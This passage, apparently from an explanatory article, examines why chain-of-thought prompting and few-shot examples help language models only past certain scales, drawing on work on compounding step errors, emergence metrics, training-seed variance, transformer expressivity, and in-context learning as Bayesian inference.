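| PaLM size | Direct answering (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Implied p | p needed to match direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The smallest model falls just short of the crossing point. Its implied reliability per step is about half that of the largest model, but its score is only about a fourteenth as high. The required p also rises with model size because larger models are better at answering directly.

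Anything that makes single steps more reliable should lower the technique threshold. This fits UL2's results on SVAMP, where the gain from chain of thought grew once a program corrected the model's arithmetic. The formula also implies little gain on problems that need only one operation, which fits the largest GPT-3 doing slightly worse on them when it wrote out steps.

### When one step affects the next

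The product is exact if p means the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, but using one value of p for every step and every problem is a simplification. Suppose a model always gets the steps right on half the problems and gets each step right only 20% of the time on the rest. Its average p is 0.6, but it solves about 50% of four-step problems, not the 13% predicted by using 0.6 for every problem. A model that misreads a question may also get every step wrong, so failures cluster in some problems.

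The formula also assumes that the model cannot correct its errors. If the model in the first example corrected half of its mistakes, working in steps would become more accurate than answering directly at p ≈ 0.24 instead of 0.62. Small models seem to have little of this ability, since their accuracy fell sharply when Aravindan and Kejriwal planted errors in the models' working.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, allow errors of different sizes instead of treating each step as right or wrong. They treat a chain of thought as a series of smaller questions, each of which depends on the earlier questions and answers. For example, a model can work out 7 × 26 by computing 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. A model that has learned only single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition can solve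 the problem this way, even if its training included no two-digit multiplication.

The cost is that an early mistake changes the later questions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of two parts: the error from arriving at the wrong last question, and the error the model would make on the right one. In the simplest case, the first part grows in proportion to:

1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−2)

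where K is the number of steps and r is the factor by which one step magnifies an error from the step before. For ten steps, the sum is about 2 if r is 0.5, 9 if r is 1, and 511 if r is 2. Two models with equally accurate single steps could therefore get very different results from a chain of thought. These are worst-case limits for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Zhang and colleagues did not measure r in a real model, so the theory can't yet predict at what size steps begin to help.

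### Smooth progress and all-or-nothing scores

The same arithmetic is behind a well-known argument that emergence is partly an illusion. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, consider a task with an answer L tokens long, such as a sum with L digits. If a model gets each token right with probability p, then:

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

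expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to a five-digit answer.

| p | Whole answer right | Wrong digits, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score for complete answers stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look sharper. At p = 0.3, a model would get only about one answer in 400 right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

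Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but found that assuming independence reproduced the general shape of published results. They prompted GPT-3 models of four sizes with two examples each of two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of token errors in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

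They found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench. Only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics showed emergence in a set of hand-labeled results, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. When they rescored LaMDA's answers on some of those tasks with the continuous Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing strict metrics.

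This argument concerns how sharp and predictable a threshold is. The low scores are still correct, because a sum with four of its five digits right is wrong. In a chain of thought, a failed step usually changes the final answer, so partial credit for the other steps would not make the model more useful. But the argument does make a score near zero weaker evidence that a model completely lacks an ability.

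### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti and colleagues question the rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps in BIG-Bench. The rule divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighboring sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 85 / 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although the last step looks like a clear jump.

Continuous metrics don't always remove the jump either. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam test, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. Both measures improved beyond chance only once pretraining loss fell below about 2.2, the same threshold as for accuracy. The Brier score started improving earlier, but only toward 0.75, the chance level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the jump on MMLU remained when they used the Brier score.

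Both exams are multiple-choice, and the comparisons of formats suggest that much of the jump comes from learning to answer by letter. The word problems in GSM8K don't have lettered answers, and their scores also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. But Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by whether the final answer was exactly right, so compounding errors could have produced that threshold.

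Du and colleagues also connect their loss threshold to model size. For models trained on the same amount of text, loss falls with size as:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no model size could remove, and N₀ and α are constants. If a better prompt moved the task threshold from a loss of η₁ to a higher loss of η₂, the required model size would shrink by a factor of:

[(η₂ − L∞) / (η₁ − L∞)]^(1/α)

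With invented values of L∞ = 1.8 and α = 0.25, raising the threshold from 2.2 to 2.3 would allow a model about 2.4 times smaller to reach it. The same improvement in the prompt corresponds to a larger difference in size as loss approaches its floor.

### Thresholds that depend on luck in training

Single training runs add another complication. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the counting experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, and also trained models to add long numbers. Their paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

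For each model size, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds, using sums with up to 35 digits, and tested them on sums with 40. To make the task easier to learn, the researchers gave the models position markers and had them write their answers in reverse order. Single-layer models of every width were perfect at the training lengths but always failed on the longer sums. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but they became the majority only at larger sizes.

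The threshold could thus be either the smallest size at which any run succeeds or the size at which a typical run does. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 20% chance of seeing the first success at the smallest size, 40% at the second and 32% at the third, and an 8% chance of seeing no success at all.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The models still fell into two groups on this continuous measure, so strict scoring did not cause the division between success and failure.

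They found a similar division on MMLU. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values, then trained the models on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models near 0% had not learned to answer with a letter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format reliably from the same mix.

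Luck in training makes it harder to find the absolute size at which an ability appears. It affects comparisons between prompts less, because researchers can try both prompts on the same trained models. Still, with only one model per size, a better prompt could appear to move the threshold a long way just because training went well for one small model.

### What one pass can't compute

The pⁿ model takes the success rate of direct answering as given. Research on expressivity, meaning what a network could compute with the best possible weights, suggests why that rate can be low.

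Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. A longer problem doesn't add layers, so one pass through the network can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the network stores its numbers with limited precision, a single pass can do no more than a family of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits can count, but their depth stays the same as the input grows.

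Some tasks seem to need a longer sequence of steps. One example is finding the final order of five cards in a row after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. A person would apply the instructions one at a time. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a version with 60 possible rearrangements. They state that on long enough lists, no circuit of fixed depth can do better than guessing, which is right about 1.7% of the time.

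Writing steps removes this limit because the model reads everything it has written so far before producing the next token. If it writes down the order of the cards after every instruction, each pass has to apply only one instruction. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal went on to show how a transformer's power grows with the number of written steps. If that number can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems got longer.

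Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic and systems of equations. A network of fixed depth can answer these problems directly only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, but a network of constant size can write out a derivation in ordinary mathematical notation.

Proofs that a task is possible usually construct weights that simulate a simple computer, with the written tokens as its memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes this method and notes that the larger classes of problems are believed but not proved to be beyond TC⁰. The written words are not essential, since a network that repeats its layers internally can match the deterministic computations of a chain of thought in the same number of rounds, according to a proof cited in *A Formal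 Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025).

### From possible weights to trained models

The negative results apply to every possible set of weights. The positive ones show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. If a constant-size network can do arithmetic in steps, then size alone did not prevent the small models of 2022 from using chain of thought. They may have lacked the right weights because they didn't learn the steps reliably from their training text. With suitable training, 40-million-parameter models learned to add using a scratchpad.

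The negative results also have little bearing on short problems, because they concern what happens as problems grow without limit. A typical GSM8K problem takes only a few steps, and the largest GPT-3 has 96 layers. The results don't explain the failures on coin flips either, because that task requires only checking whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a TC⁰ circuit can do.

He and colleagues tested the theory on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, using small transformers that mostly had four layers. Models trained to write the running result solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps before the answer. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists and failed on longer ones. Adding layers increased the length they could handle.

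This is one reason scale might matter when a model answers directly, since larger models usually have more layers. But depth grows much more slowly than parameter count. GPT-3's largest version has 1,400 times as many parameters as its smallest but only eight times as many layers. On a task that requires operations in sequence, writing out the steps could therefore help as much as a very large increase in model size.

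The theory also predicts that filler can't replace the steps on such tasks, which is consistent with the row-of-dots ablation. On MATH500 and AIME, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 points when He and colleagues erased their chains of thought. But nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on those tests, and a model trained to reason before it answers may do badly without its steps just because it wasn't trained to answer without them.

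### Why local training data makes steps useful

Steps help even with a question as short as "What is the climate of France's capital?", and expressivity can't explain why. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests that the cause is in the training text. Pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of Paris. A model can connect the two by first writing that the capital is Paris.

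In terms of probability, the model knows how A relates to B and how B relates to C, but has never seen A and C together. It can combine what it knows:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The chance of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A model that skips B may fall back on how common C is overall.

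To test this, Prystawski and colleagues generated networks of 100 true-or-false variables that influence one another. They trained a small transformer on a million text samples from each of ten networks. Each sample listed the values of some variables, such as "X42=1". They kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together, then asked the model to predict one member of a pair from the other.

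They varied which variables appeared together in training and compared the model's direct predictions with those it made after filling in other variables of its choice.

| Training samples | Did intermediate variables help? |
|---|---|
| Variables close together in the network | Yes, substantially |
| Variables grouped by the structure of a different network | No reliable improvement |
| Nearly all the variables at once | Little or no improvement |

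With the first kind of data, the model usually generated useful intermediate variables without any examples of reasoning. In 70% of cases, these variables captured the whole connection between the two variables, compared with 34% when the groups came from the wrong network. Forcing the model to fill in irrelevant variables didn't help. When a pair had appeared together in training, direct prediction was almost perfect, so steps were unnecessary.

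Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on it made accurate predictions with steps after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the pairs withheld from the other models, needed more than three times as much training to predict as well directly. But each prediction with steps was an average over ten chains, and errors were larger with fewer chains.

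This is one of the clearest cases of steps drawing on knowledge the model already has, since the prompt supplied no method. Prystawski and colleagues say their findings apply more to zero-shot chain of thought than to prompts with worked examples. They got similar results with several architectures but did not look for the smallest model that benefits. Their results suggest that changing the training data could move the technique threshold even if model size stays the same, as seems to have happened with Microsoft's Phi models in the comparison by Ruan and colleagues.

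### An ability that appears before the prompt can reach it

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for when a model gains a latent ability. They used models that generate images, because they could easily check whether an output had the right color and size. The models trained on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, and were tested on drawing a small blue circle, a combination they had never seen.

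The prompt was a set of numbers that specified color and size. At intervals during training, Park and colleagues tried the ordinary prompt and two alternatives. One specified a more intense blue than usual, and the other shifted the model's internal representation of the prompt toward "blue" or "small".

With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did within the experiment. With either alternative prompt, every run succeeded at about 6,000 steps. Even when the ordinary prompt worked, it therefore took about 1.3 times as much training.

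Neither alternative worked before about 6,000 training steps. Then both methods suddenly began to work at the same point, which is good evidence that the model had just gained the ability and that later training mainly taught it to respond to the ordinary prompt. Park and colleagues found the same kind of gap with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, a model still did not draw women wearing hats when prompted, but it could when the researchers changed its internal representations.

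Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general have such hidden abilities. This remains a hypothesis for language models, and reasoning may not work like combining a color with a size. The adjustments also relied on knowing which features the image should have, whereas a researcher usually can't identify a direction inside a language model that represents the solution to a word problem.

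### Examples as evidence about the task

A few-shot prompt can also help by showing which task the user means. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually has a consistent theme. To predict its next words, a model has to infer that theme from the earlier text. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it can use the same skill to infer that "Marie Curie was" should be followed by a nationality rather than an occupation.

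Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme or task a concept. The model's prediction is an average over the concepts it knows, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose the model has already learned both tasks, so the examples only have to select one. It initially gives nationality a 10% chance and occupation 90%, and each example is nine times as probable if the task is nationality. The chance of nationality rises to 50% after one example, 90% after two, and about 99% after three.

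Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this process leads to the best possible predictions if each example adds more evidence about the task than the prompt's unnatural layout takes away. The questions in the examples also provide evidence, which may be why random labels did so little harm in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

A test of the theory used small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, but not when the training text had only one concept or the prompt used concepts absent from training. The table shows accuracy (%) with 64 examples for two vocabularies. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

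| Model | Parameters | Loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy | Loss, 100-token vocabulary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2 | 1.59 | 67.4 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2 | 1.42 | 84.6 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7 | 1.43 | 88.7 |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8 | 1.44 | 95.8 |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer used examples better than the 12-layer one despite having almost the same loss. The margins of error overlap, so this may not be a real exception to the rule that loss determines performance. The LSTM is a clearer exception. It had the fewest parameters and the highest accuracy, perhaps because it works similarly to the process that generated the text.

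The theory assumes a model that has learned its training text perfectly, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of size. A natural extension is that smaller models distinguish tasks less sharply. If each example were only three times as probable under the right task, rather than nine times, a model would need four examples instead of two to assign that task a 90% probability. More examples should therefore help a small model that has learned a task but fails to identify it from the prompt, though not one that never learned it.

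GPT-3's results on two-digit addition partly fit this. One example greatly helped the 13-billion-parameter model but left the smallest models with near-zero accuracy, presumably because they couldn't add. In some of the artificial tests, models did worse with a few examples than with none, as small GPT-3 models did on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy until the model has seen enough examples to make up for it.

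The account fits less well when a prompt defines something new, such as "foo" as the label for a negative review. Large language models learned such labels, although the artificial models failed on new concepts. The account could still hold if matching arbitrary labels to categories was itself a task in the language models' training, but it becomes hard to test if it treats every success as a familiar task.

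*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian explanation of few-shot prompting and lists several later versions. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence against this explanation, a finding that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that a model's predictions not drift, on average, as it adds its own predicted data to the prompt. A true Bayesian learner would satisfy it when the order of the examples carries no information. Language models may therefore use examples to identify a task without weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule.
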